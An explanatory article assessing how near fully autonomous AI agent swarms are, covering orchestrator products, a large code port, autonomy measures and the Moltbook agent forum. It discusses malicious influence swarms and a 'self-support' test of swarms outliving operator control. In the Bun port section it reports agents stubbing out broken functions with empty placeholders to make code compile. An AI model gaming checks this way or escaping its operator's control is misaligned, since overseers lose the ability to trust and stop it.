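# How close fully autonomous AI agent swarms on the internet are to deployment

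## What a fully autonomous swarm is and what it needs

An AI agent swarm is a group of language-model agents that exchange information or divide work towards a shared goal. A fully autonomous swarm on the internet would pursue its goal on public websites and networks with no person directing it, and would keep itself running. The word "swarm" comes from the study of ants and bees, whose colonies do things that no single insect plans. Computer scientists borrowed it for groups of simple programs that follow local rules, and companies and researchers now apply it loosely to groups of language models. How close such swarms are to deployment therefore depends a good deal on which systems count as swarms.

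### How one agent works

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in response. On its own it cannot open a web page or send an email. An agent is a language model that other software runs in a loop and supplies with tools, such as a web browser, an email login or a program for running code. Hannah Moran of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines agents as "models using tools in a loop" (Willison, 2025).

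Anthropic's *agent loop*, part of the documentation for its programming agent Claude Code, describes each step. The model first receives a request and a list of available tools. It responds with text, a tool request, or both. The surrounding software runs any requested tool and returns the result to the model, which responds again. The loop ends when a response contains no tool request. In the documentation's example, a programmer asks the agent in one sentence to fix some failing tests. On the first turn, the agent runs the tests and gets three failures. On the second, it reads the two relevant files. On the third, it edits one of them and reruns the tests, and on the fourth, it reports that all three pass.

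Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the same loop as three equations. At step t, the agent chooses an action from its history, αₜ = π(hₜ). The environment returns an observation, oₜ = E(αₜ). The software then adds the action and observation to the history, hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (αₜ, oₜ). The decision rule π is the language model, so what an agent does at step 40 depends on what its history still contains by then.

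That history has a maximum length, because a model can take in only so much text at once (its context window). When Claude Code approaches the limit, the software replaces older exchanges with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. Standing rules therefore go in a file that the software adds to every request. Agents keep memory for weeks in much the same way, by writing notes to files and reading them back later. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes agents that each have their own workspace, files and memory, and that run whether or not anyone is talking to them. OpenClaw is free software that connects a model to messaging services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack.

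An agent like this still needs something to start the loop when nobody is typing. A timer called a heartbeat does this by waking the agent at regular intervals. In the spring of 2026, OpenClaw's default setting woke the agent every 30 minutes and pointed it to a short checklist. One sample checklist has the agent look for urgent email every half hour and upcoming meetings every two hours. If nothing needed attention, the agent replied with a fixed code word, which the software discarded. OpenClaw has since dropped the name but kept the timer. According to its *Heartbeat migration*, the old heartbeats became ordinary scheduled jobs, and a new installation gets a "Proactive check", normally every 30 minutes. Each wake-up costs money because providers bill for text by the token, or word fragment. A heartbeat used roughly 100,000 tokens with the full conversation history attached, compared with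 2,000 to 5,000 when the agent started afresh.

### Four things that people call a swarm

The oldest kind is the scripted botnet, a set of accounts that carry out a fixed program, such as posting the same slogan at the same hour. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes earlier botnets as mostly copying and pasting messages at scale. Even a very large scripted botnet contains no agents, because nothing in it chooses an action based on the last result.

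A fleet consists of real agents that work separately. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes one in which a user hands out several independent tasks and each session reports only to the user. Ten thousand such agents would still be a fleet, because none would act differently if the others stopped.

Many current papers and products use "swarm" for an orchestrator with sub-agents. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines an "Agent Swarm" this way. The orchestrator splits a job into parts and creates sub-agents while the job is running. It gives each one a role, a model, a set of tools and the background it needs, then combines what they send back. These systems are tightly centralised, so the swarm fails if the orchestrator fails. *SwarmBench* tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems of eight types. The best, GPT-5.4, averaged about 50 points out of 100. The models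 were generally worse at combining results than at splitting the job or handing out the parts, the other two skills scored.

Agents can also coordinate without a leader. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) covers systems in which agents pass information directly to each other and each agent decides locally where to send it. Agents can coordinate without direct messages too. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026), agents have no roles and send no messages. They improve a shared piece of work, and each reacts to the state in which the others left it, much as ants react to a scent trail. Agents could therefore coordinate through any place where they can leave text for other agents to read, even one built for another purpose.

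Real systems mix these designs, which shouldn't be ranked as stages of progress. Kim and colleagues compared single agents, fleets, orchestrated groups, groups of equals and a hybrid across 260 configurations, with the same tools, prompts and computing budgets. On financial analysis, orchestrated groups scored 80.8% higher than a single agent, and groups of equals scored 74.5% higher. On web browsing, groups of equals gained 9.2%, orchestrated groups gained almost nothing, and fleets did 35% worse. On a planning task in a crafting game, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may shift the sizes of these effects, but the pattern makes sense because a group gains when a job splits into parts that can be done independently, and otherwise the agents use their computing budget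 to keep each other informed.

### The definition in *Science*

None of this says how independent a swarm has to be before "autonomous" is a fair description. A policy article in the journal *Science* offers a usable standard. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

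- The agents keep persistent identities and memory.
- They coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content.
- They adapt in real time to engagement, to cues from the platform and to human responses.
- They operate with minimal human oversight.
- They can deploy across platforms.

Schroeder and 21 colleagues drew up this list with influence campaigns in mind, and their main worry is that thousands of invented people agreeing with one another could pass for public opinion. But only one property on the list, varying tone and content, is a means of disguise. A group of agents would have all the others if it maintained free software under openly labelled accounts on several code-hosting sites, divided up the bug reports, and changed its approach when a test failed or a volunteer objected. Schroeder and colleagues also write that, with clear disclosure and no impersonation,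 such tools might help people who lack the time or language skills take part in civic life.

The definition excludes scripted botnets, which do not adapt, and fleets, which do not coordinate, but it allows a swarm to have a centre. The paper describes a single adversary operating thousands of personas that adapt locally and synchronise from time to time with a central node. An orchestrator with sub-agents could therefore qualify, and so could a group of equals. The definition also allows some oversight, as long as it is "minimal".

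### How much a person still does

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for undersea teleoperation. For agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels according to the role left to the user, from one who directs the work throughout to an observer who can do little more than watch and switch the agent off. Four coarser degrees are enough for swarms:

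- Approving each action. An assistant drafts replies to a person's email and sends nothing until that person presses a button.
- Setting each task. Someone asks an agent to book a table for six on Friday. The agent searches, compares and books, then waits for the next request.
- Setting one campaign goal. A school committee tells a group of agents to fill the summer fair, and for a month the agents write posts, answer questions and chase stallholders without further instructions.
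- None. A shop closes, the owner forgets about the agents that handled its customer messages, and the agents go on replying.

Moving down this list takes less new technology than one might expect. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes how users of Claude Code can hand over their work one piece at a time. They can state a goal, and a second model checks the result and sends the agent back to work until it meets the goal or reaches its turn limit. They can also run the agent on a schedule. If they combine the two and use a setting that stops the agent from asking for permission, one instruction can have agents check a feedback channel every hour, fix the bugs reported there and answer each report until someone turns the routine off. Such an instruction already comes close to a single campaign goal.

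Feng and colleagues rightly conclude from cases like this that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Their example is an agent that runs all day unsupervised but has only a calculator, so it has a great deal of autonomy and can do almost nothing. A lack of supervision is therefore weak evidence that a group of agents is capable, and what the agents achieve when left alone is better evidence. "Minimal human oversight" best fits the third degree, in which the swarm gets one campaign goal and no further direction. A fully autonomous swarm would have to work at the fourth.

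### Why self-support is a sixth test

The forgotten shop's agents will stop when the bank card on file expires. A swarm could have all five properties in Schroeder and colleagues' definition and still depend on its operator, the person or organisation that starts the agents, sets their goal and pays for them. The operator could then end the swarm by ceasing to pay. This reference therefore adds a sixth test, self-support, which a swarm meets if it can get and keep the accounts, money and computing power it needs to go on running without an operator.

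This dependence is literal in current software. A Claude Code user can set a single spending cap for the main agent and its sub-agents. Once spending reaches the cap, the software blocks new sub-agents and stops those still running in the background. A loop that runs on the user's own computer ends when the user turns the computer off.

Self-support should be kept separate from the other five tests because it concerns whether the operator can still stop the swarm by no longer paying for it, while the others concern what the swarm can do. A swarm with a paying operator can do as much good or harm as one without, and a satisfied operator will keep paying.

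### The technical part behind each test

No test requires a machine of an unfamiliar kind. For each one it is possible to name the component that would meet it.

| Test | What the swarm must do | Technical part that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity and memory | Appear as the same participants over weeks and build on what happened earlier | Accounts with stored logins, plus files or a database that each agent reads when it wakes |
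| Coordination | Divide work or share findings towards one goal | An orchestrator, direct messages, or a shared task list or message board |
| Adaptation | Change course in response to results and to people | Tool results that flow back into the loop, with a measure of success and a record of what worked |
| Little human involvement | Work from one campaign goal without further direction | A heartbeat or schedule, standing permissions, and a second model that checks the work |
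| Reach across platforms | Act on several sites and services | A browser the agent can control, or direct software connections, with an account on each service |
| Self-support | Keep running without an operator | A means of earning and paying, rented servers, and a model that the operator cannot switch off |

Agents need more than a message channel to coordinate, because two of them may otherwise start the same job. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes one solution, in which a lead agent writes tasks to a shared list and each task is marked pending, in progress or completed. An agent that finishes its task claims the next free one, and the software uses a file lock during the claim to stop two agents from taking the same task. A task that depends on unfinished work can't be claimed until that work is done. Each agent also has a mailbox, a file that the other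 agents can write to.

Agents usually adapt without any change to the model. The results of their actions are added to their history or notes, and they take these into account when choosing what to do next. A swarm can also adapt through training. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), agents with no central coordinator learn from feedback on their tasks how to act and which of them should act at a given moment. The trained groups adjusted to new goals in crafting tasks faster than a single agent did. The paper describes today's agent swarms as limited in their ability to organise themselves.

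A swarm's ability to support itself depends as much on its choice of model as on money. A swarm that runs on a company's hosted model needs that company's consent, since the company can close its account. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, removes that dependence, but the swarm then has to find and pay for hardware powerful enough to run it.

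## Products that run many agents for one user

Anyone with a paid subscription can now run dozens of agents on a single job. Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, each sell a product in which an orchestrator directs sub-agents. All three publicly document how the agents divide the work, and one engineer has published a detailed account of a very large job.

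### How one job runs

Claude Code offers several ways to run agents together. The largest is the dynamic workflow, which Anthropic describes as a script that orchestrates many sub-agents at once. The model writes the script for the job, and ordinary software runs it. The script keeps the plan and the intermediate results, and the model receives only the final answer. In simpler arrangements, the model orchestrates the agents itself, deciding what to do after each result. Every result goes into the model's history, and reports from a hundred agents could fill it.

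Suppose a programmer wants to find every part of a website's code that fails to check whether a visitor has logged in. The model writes a script with two stages. In the usual setup, Claude Code shows the programmer the planned stages and asks for approval, and the programmer can read the script first. One sub-agent then lists the relevant files. The script starts another sub-agent for each file and gives it the file's name and the question to answer. Each sub-agent has its own tools and permissions. It also has its own context window, so it starts without the others' histories. The script can't open files or run commands itself, so the agents do both.

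The script can require each sub-agent to answer in a fixed format, which makes the answers easy to combine. If an answer still has the wrong format after five attempts, the software reports an error. The script can also start agents that only look for faults in the first group's reports. Anthropic's built-in research workflow checks claims from the web this way. Its final report leaves out claims that failed the check and separately lists any that the checking agents could not examine.

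Agents also stall, and when a sub-agent produces no output for long enough, Anthropic's software restarts it from its original instructions, up to five times. The restarted agent doesn't have the history of the previous attempt, but any files that attempt changed stay changed, so the agent may start from a half-finished edit. If the sixth attempt stalls, a script running a batch of agents continues with that result missing.

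Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* says that an interrupted job picks up where it left off. According to the documentation, however, if a script starts four agents in order and the second fails, restarting the run repeats the second, third and fourth, even if the last two had already finished.

Anthropic's *A harness for every task* describes patterns the model combines when writing these scripts. In one, an agent sorts incoming tasks by type and sends each type to a different agent. In another, the script splits a task into many small steps, runs an agent on each and merges the results.

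Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, leaves more of the coordination to the model. In an example from OpenAI's *Subagents*, a user asks for a code change to be reviewed on six points, such as security and bugs, with one agent per point. Codex starts the six agents, waits for all of them and returns a single summary. It can also take a spreadsheet and start one agent per row. Each agent has to report a result exactly once, and Codex marks the row with an error if its agent exits without reporting. OpenAI also offers software developers a version that gives the main agent tools to create, message, wait for and interrupt its sub-agents.

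OpenAI and Anthropic both offer settings that let the model decide when to use a group of agents. In June 2026, Codex started sub-agents only when the user asked for them. By September, OpenAI had documented an "Ultra" setting, for eligible accounts, that lets ChatGPT hand suitable work to sub-agents without being asked. Anthropic's similar setting lets Claude plan a workflow for every substantial task in a session.

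### How Moonshot trains its orchestrator

Kimi's Agent Swarm relies on an orchestrator and has no script for the user to inspect. According to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, the orchestrator decides how to split the job, what role each sub-agent should have and how many to start. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. It left the sub-agents unchanged, which made it easier to tell which part of the system was responsible for a result.

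In training, the orchestrator could fail by handing the whole job to one sub-agent or by creating pointless subtasks to make the work look parallel. To prevent both, Moonshot based the reward on the quality of the final result, how much of the work ran in parallel, and the share of subtasks that the agents completed. Moonshot also counted the steps taken by the slowest sub-agent at each stage, so splitting a job into more parts helped only if it made the whole job finish sooner.

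Moonshot claims that the swarm finishes about 4.5 times faster than a single agent, but its own benchmark result implies a smaller speedup. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the swarm cut the number of steps on the slowest path by about 40%, which would make it roughly 1.7 times faster if every step took equally long. Accuracy rose from 15.9% to 33.3%. The larger speed figure comes from very wide searches, such as finding the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches, for which Moonshot used 300 sub-agents. Searches like that can be divided almost perfectly among sub-agents because no niche depends on another.

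### Present limits

| | Claude Code dynamic workflows (October 2026) | Codex sub-agents (June 2026) | Kimi Agent Swarm (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at once | 16 by default, adjustable up to 256 | 6 by default, adjustable | Up to 300 |
| Size of a job | 1,000 agents per run | One layer of sub-agents by default | About 4,000 steps |
| Running time | No overall limit listed | 30 minutes per worker by default in spreadsheet jobs | No limit listed |

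Limits on the number of sub-agents and tool calls have risen quickly. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* listed limits of 100 sub-agents and about 1,500 tool calls for the version released in January 2026. The April version raised them to 300 sub-agents and about 4,000 tool calls.

Ordinary use involves far fewer agents than the caps allow. Claude Code's default guideline for the model is to use fewer than ten agents in a workflow, and the software warns the user when a run schedules more than 25. The caps have more to do with cost and computer resources than with any known point at which coordination breaks down. Anthropic says the 1,000-agent limit is meant to prevent runaway loops. OpenAI discourages letting sub-agents start their own sub-agents because a broad instruction can then start many agents and run up a large bill.

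### The Bun port

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used Claude Code to translate Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun's command-line tool gets over 22 million downloads a month. Zig leaves programmers to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused a long series of crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate it. The job took 11 days in May 2026, with about 50 workflows and up to 64 agents running at a time.

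Before any agent translated a file, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. A workflow then worked out from the code how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded the answers in a second guide. Sumner read over both guides himself, then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files.

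For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for errors in it and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer found a passage, which the compiler had accepted, that would have released memory while another component was still using it.

About two minutes into the full run, agents sharing one copy of the code began setting aside and wiping out each other's unfinished work. Sumner had Claude add a rule against the commands responsible, and he later split the agents across four copies of the code, with 16 agents in each. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, but none of the translated code worked yet when they finished.

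The next stage began with about 16,000 compiler errors. Sumner told the agents to get the code to compile, and they did so partly by replacing broken functions with empty placeholders. They also added long comments to justify their workarounds. He then told reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours. Later, some of Bun's more demanding tests filled the disk and crashed the machine several times.

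In each case, Sumner changed the instructions or the setup and left the agents to repair the code. He spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows, reading their output and looking for such problems. At the end, he confirmed that the tests were running and had not been skipped, tried the program by hand and merged the new code into the main version.

He also started with an unusually good way to measure success. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version without translation. On one Linux system, about 60,000 tests make almost 1.4 million checks. Every failed test gave the agents a specific next task. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Agents asked to write a company's strategy would have no comparable measure of success.

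Even these tests missed some errors. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke because of it, and his team has fixed them all. In one, an agent had left a temporary number in the code, which cut the maximum number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit. The first Rust version also fixes 128 bugs that the last Zig version still has.

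Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes both Claude Code and the model he used, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The 11 days, the single supervising engineer and the comparison with a year's work all come from him. The comparison is the weakest because it estimates a project that nobody carried out. Willison (2026), an independent developer, found that his own copy of Claude Code contained a Bun version number that Bun had not yet released. This gives some outside support to Sumner's claim that Anthropic had already shipped the Rust version to its users.

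Anthropic runs far more agents internally. In September 2026, it reported that about 30,000 were running at once on its most-used internal platform for research and engineering. The figure doesn't show how many of them were working together. If every job had used as many agents as the Bun port did at its peak, the 30,000 would have been divided among about 470 separate jobs, which would be a fleet of swarms by the definitions used here.

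### How much one agent can do unaided

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures what a single agent can do without the supervisor and fellow agents that Sumner's agents had. Its measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In that data, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

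METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the May figure shows mainly that the model had reached the limit of what those tasks can measure. METR did not consider its June figures for another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, robust either. There are other reasons for caution. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can keep running, and an agent may finish a task much faster than a person would. Most of METR's tasks involve software and have a clear correct result. A 50% success rate is also far too low for most work that nobody will check, and the horizon at 80% is shorter.

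The Bun port amounts to roughly 6,000 hours of human work, or three engineers working for a year, which is hundreds of times the longest horizon that METR can measure. Spread over 1,448 files, though, that is about four hours per file, which is well within reach of a recent model. The division is crude, since much of the work came after the translation, when the agents had to make the files function together. Still, it shows how a group of agents can finish a job far too long for any one of them, provided that the job splits into pieces one agent can manage and there is a way to check each piece.

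### When more agents help

The structure of a job can matter more to a group of agents' success than how reliable each agent is. If 20 agents independently attempt a hard problem that each solves 5% of the time, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. If a job instead has 20 steps, each dependent on the one before, and an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, the chance of getting every step right is also 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

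Both figures assume that the attempts or steps are independent. Twenty copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chance of a success among 20 attempts is often lower than 64%. Someone also has to recognise the right answer. Tests can identify a working program, but it is hard to tell a correct forecast from the other 19.

Checking can make the second job much more likely to succeed. Suppose a reviewer catches every mistake and the agent gets one more try at each failed step, again with a 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time, and all 20 succeed 95% of the time. If the reviewer catches only half of the mistakes, all 20 steps still succeed 59% of the time, compared with 36% with no review. That improvement is a good reason to spend money on agents that only criticise, as Sumner did when he assigned two reviewers to every writer.

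Experiments, including the comparison of agent groups by Kim and colleagues described above, broadly agree with the arithmetic. In the first version of their paper, from December 2025, agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent. Groups with an orchestrator amplified them 4.4 times, because the orchestrator could catch some mistakes before they reached the final answer. In the same version, adding agents helped little or made results worse once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. That threshold may have changed since then, because the models have improved.

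On web browsing, Kim and colleagues found almost no gain from an orchestrator, but Moonshot reports that its swarm doubled accuracy on a similar test. Two differences could explain the apparent conflict. Moonshot trained its orchestrator to delegate, while Kim and colleagues used general-purpose models. Kim and colleagues also gave every arrangement the same computing budget, whereas Moonshot warns customers that Agent Swarm uses significantly more credits than an ordinary agent task. Some of the swarm's advantage may therefore come from using more computing power rather than from coordination.

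Groups of agents also fail in ways that a single agent can't. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures found in 150 records of earlier multi-agent systems into 14 types. Some came from the design of the system, such as unclear roles. Others arose between agents, as when one withheld information that another needed or ignored what it had been told. In a third group, the agents stopped too early or failed to check the result properly. The models in that study are now old, so its failure rates are a poor guide to current products.

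Several types of failure persist in Claude Code's experimental agent teams, which share a task list. Anthropic warns that the lead agent may decide that the team has finished while tasks remain, or start doing the work itself instead of waiting for the other agents. Team members sometimes fail to mark a task as complete, which blocks every task that depends on it.

Anthropic recommends starting with three to five agents in a team, and using a single session for work whose steps depend on each other. It says three focused agents often do better than five scattered ones. OpenAI tells developers to keep short tasks and dependent steps in the main agent. Neither company publishes measurements to support this advice, but it is more credible because both would earn more if customers ran more agents.

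### Which of the six tests these products meet

All three products meet the test of coordination because their agents divide work towards one goal. In Claude Code and Codex, the agents can also message each other.

The products adapt well within a job, retrying when a check fails, but the Bun port suggests a limit. The agents corrected thousands of individual errors, but Sumner was the one who noticed that they were overwriting each other's work or filling the code with placeholders, and changed the process. Agents that could reliably make such corrections themselves would need much less supervision.

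The amount of human involvement varies with the settings and the job. A user can approve a workflow once and return for the result, and some safeguards involve less oversight than their names suggest. For example, when a member of an agent team submits a plan for approval, Claude Code approves it automatically in the lead agent's session, although edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks. One agent can't consent on the user's behalf, and the keyword that starts a workflow works only when a person types it. For a well-defined research question, these products need little more from the user than a single goal, but the Bun port needed an expert's attention for most of 11 days.

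A sub-agent keeps its identity and memory for only one job. It starts with no past and disappears once it returns its result, leaving behind only files such as Sumner's guides. The assistants that people run with OpenClaw, by contrast, keep the same files and messaging accounts for weeks. These products also work across platforms only to a limited extent. The research tools read thousands of web pages, and users can connect Claude Code to outside services, but most of the work stays in one folder of code or goes into one finished report.

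None of the products supports itself. The user sets the goal and pays for every agent. The Bun port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Access to the model can also stop for reasons that neither the user nor the agents control. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that Fable was unavailable at the time of a meeting with Sumner in San Francisco because the US government had imposed export controls on it.

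## Moltbook, a public network for AI agents

Moltbook is an internet forum on which only AI agents are supposed to write. Its agents belong to thousands of different people and no orchestrator assigns them work, so they would have to organize any joint activity themselves. Within days of its launch in January 2026, agents appeared to be founding a religion, inventing a secret language and turning against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". If the agents did these things unprompted, a large part of an autonomous swarm already existed in public.

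### OpenClaw, the software behind most of the agents

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, the free assistant software described earlier. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published its first version in November 2025. OpenClaw runs on the owner's machine and sends text to a language model, which a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI usually hosts. The owner can connect the agent to email, calendars and other accounts, which lets it send an email or accept an invitation in the owner's name.

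NVIDIA's *Workspace Files* lists the text files each agent keeps, including separate files for its persona and tone, facts about its owner, and its rules of behaviour. The agent also has a folder of dated daily notes and a long-term memory file distilled from them. According to OpenClaw's *agent workspace*, the software loads the operating instructions at the start of every session.

An owner signs an agent up for Moltbook by sending it a link. The agent reads a file of instructions and registers an account, and the owner confirms the account with a post on X. After that, the heartbeat brings the agent back at intervals without anyone prompting it. On each visit it can read recent posts and then write a post, comment, vote or do nothing.

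### How large Moltbook is

Matt Schlicht, an American entrepreneur, launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. He has said he wrote none of its code and had his OpenClaw assistant build it. The site resembles Reddit, with posts, threaded comments, votes and topic communities called submolts. Agents use it through a direct software connection, and people may only read it.

Registrations passed a million within days, but the figure meant little. According to Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*, a Russian report on the launch, the security researcher Gal Nagli said he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single OpenClaw agent. The security company Wiz then found Moltbook's database open to the public, with about 17,000 human accounts behind 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. The same flaw let anyone post as any agent, so Moltbook went offline to fix it and reset every agent's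 login key.

Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 for an undisclosed sum, and Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined its AI research division. Moltbook claimed roughly 2.8 million agents, 2 million posts and over 13 million comments at that time, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), revised in October, analyses more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

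| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered agents, by Moltbook's own count in June 2026 | 2,895,874 |
| Agents with a verified human owner, by the same count | 206,839 |
| Active agents in the data of De Marzo and colleagues | About 185,000 |
| Human accounts behind the first 1.5 million agents | About 17,000 |

About 6% of registered agents have therefore been active. Registrations had almost stopped growing by June, but the number of posts seems to have at least doubled since the sale, so the site has stayed in use after its week of wide publicity. These running totals don't measure its current daily activity.

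Verification confirms only that an agent has an owner. Anyone who could copy the commands agents use could post by hand, as a *Wired* reporter did. In February, Moltbook added a puzzle that a language model can solve much faster than a person. A person can still pass the puzzle to a model or tell an agent what to post.

### Telling a timer from a person

Ning Li of Tsinghua University in Beijing looked for traces of human prompting in the times at which agents posted. An agent that posts when its heartbeat wakes it should do so at fairly even intervals, whereas an owner who tells it to post does so whenever the mood strikes. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, measured this with the coefficient of variation of the gaps between an account's posts, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean:

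CoV = σ / μ

An invented agent whose posts are 30, 30, 31 and 29 minutes apart has a mean gap of 30 minutes and a standard deviation of about 0.7 minutes, so its coefficient is about 0.02. A second invented agent, with gaps of 5, 90, 12 and 240 minutes, has a mean of about 87 minutes and a standard deviation of about 95, so its coefficient is about 1.1. Because the coefficient is a ratio, it doesn't depend on whether an agent wakes every half hour, as Schlicht described, or at most every four hours, as Moltbook's instructions specified.

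Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and left those in between unclassified. His data cover Moltbook's first fourteen days and contain 226,938 posts and 55,932 agents. Among accounts with at least five posts, he classified 15.3% as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, and left 29.9% unclassified.

Those percentages describe only 9,838 accounts. The other 82% had posted too rarely for the calculation, so Li identified fewer than 3% of all the agents as autonomous and just under 10% as human-influenced. The shares were very different in Li's first version of the paper, five days earlier, which put 26.5% of accounts in the autonomous group and 36.8% in the human-influenced one. That version covered a shorter period and required only three posts per account. Li attributes the change to the later version covering a longer period and leaving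 out the timing of comments, which had made some accounts look more regular than they were.

### What the timing can misclassify

The method assumes that an agent running on a timer posts regularly, but OpenClaw's documentation gives several reasons it might not. The timer triggers a "heartbeat" that wakes the agent but doesn't require it to do anything. The software postpones the heartbeat when the agent is busy, and an owner can restrict it to certain hours.

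The first of these has a large effect. If an agent wakes at perfectly even intervals and posts at a random fraction p of its wake-ups, the coefficient of variation is √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half of its wake-ups scores about 0.71, and one that posts at a tenth scores about 0.95. To score below 0.5, an agent would have to post at more than three-quarters of its wake-ups. A fully autonomous agent that posts only when it has something to add would therefore usually land in the unclear group.

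A nightly pause can cause an agent to be misclassified as human-influenced. An agent that posts every 30 minutes from 8:00 to 23:30 has 31 half-hour gaps each day and one gap of eight and a half hours. Its coefficient of variation is about 1.9, even though no person has intervened. For an agent on a four-hour timer that posts at 8:00, 12:00, 16:00 and 20:00, the coefficient is about 0.6. The heartbeat runs day and night by default, so this error affects only agents whose owners changed the setting. Li's data don't show how many owners did.

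The opposite error is just as easy to make. Judged by timing, a simple script that posts the same advertisement every hour looks autonomous, and so does an agent that publishes on a timer the opinions its owner wrote into its persona file. Conversely, an owner may tell an agent to look at Moltbook and leave everything else to it. Timing can at best show what triggered a post, but it can't show who decided what the post would say, which matters more for judging how independent an agent is.

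Li did not know for certain how any account was operated, so he needed an outside check. In the first version, irregular accounts were more likely to have owners with no followers on X, and their posts contained more promotion and other signs of prompting. With the larger dataset, timing had no significant relationship with either the owners' profiles or the content.

The remaining evidence came from the shutdown. Because Moltbook had reset the login keys, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and Li expected the most closely involved owners to do it first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But 36.9% is close to the overall share in the first version of the paper, and that share is 54.8% in the second version, so the contrast is probably smaller than it looks. Li also contradicts this account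 elsewhere in the paper, writing that timer-driven agents came back before human operators because they needed no reconnecting. Even if the first account is right, a quick return shows only that an owner was paying attention, and an attentive owner may still let the agent choose what to post.

The 54.8% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much of Moltbook people controlled. The true share could be much lower or higher.

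### Where the famous posts came from

Li also traced six themes that had made headlines and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. For each theme, Li took the first post to use certain keywords and checked the timing of that account's posts. Posts about consciousness, cryptocurrency promotion and "Crustafarianism", a religion about lobsters and moulting, all began with irregular accounts. The first post hostile to humanity came from an account in the unclear range. Li could not classify the accounts that first wrote about a secret language or used the phrase "my human".

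That last result is weaker than it sounds. Only four of the six accounts could be classified, and only 15.3% of all classifiable accounts were autonomous. If an account's timing were unrelated to whether it started a theme, the chance of finding no autonomous account among four would be 0.847⁴, or about 51%. The first account to use a keyword may also have had little to do with the post that later spread, especially since the keywords include common words such as "awareness" and "existence".

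Li also cites the fading of these themes after the restart, when owners had to reconnect their agents. Hostile posts about humanity fell from 0.43% of content to 0.06%, and posts about consciousness from 10.2% to 4.0%. But the phrase "my human" fell by more than consciousness did, from 17.2% to 4.4%, and Li traces it to Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with that day. A decline after the restart could therefore mean that owners had been sustaining a theme, that the site had suggested it, or that a fashion had passed.

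Crustafarianism shows how hard it is to tell whether an agent acted on its own. One user said that his agent had invented the faith while he slept, built it a website and begun to preach. Its principles include the sanctity of memory and the heartbeat as prayer, ideas an OpenClaw agent could draw from its own setup. The first version of Li's paper, however, classified the founding account's timing as very irregular, and he takes the absurd humour of its announcement as a mark of human writing. Both are weak evidence, because language models can readily produce such humour and irregular timing has the problems described above. Outsiders also cannot check what instructions the owner gave the agent before he slept.

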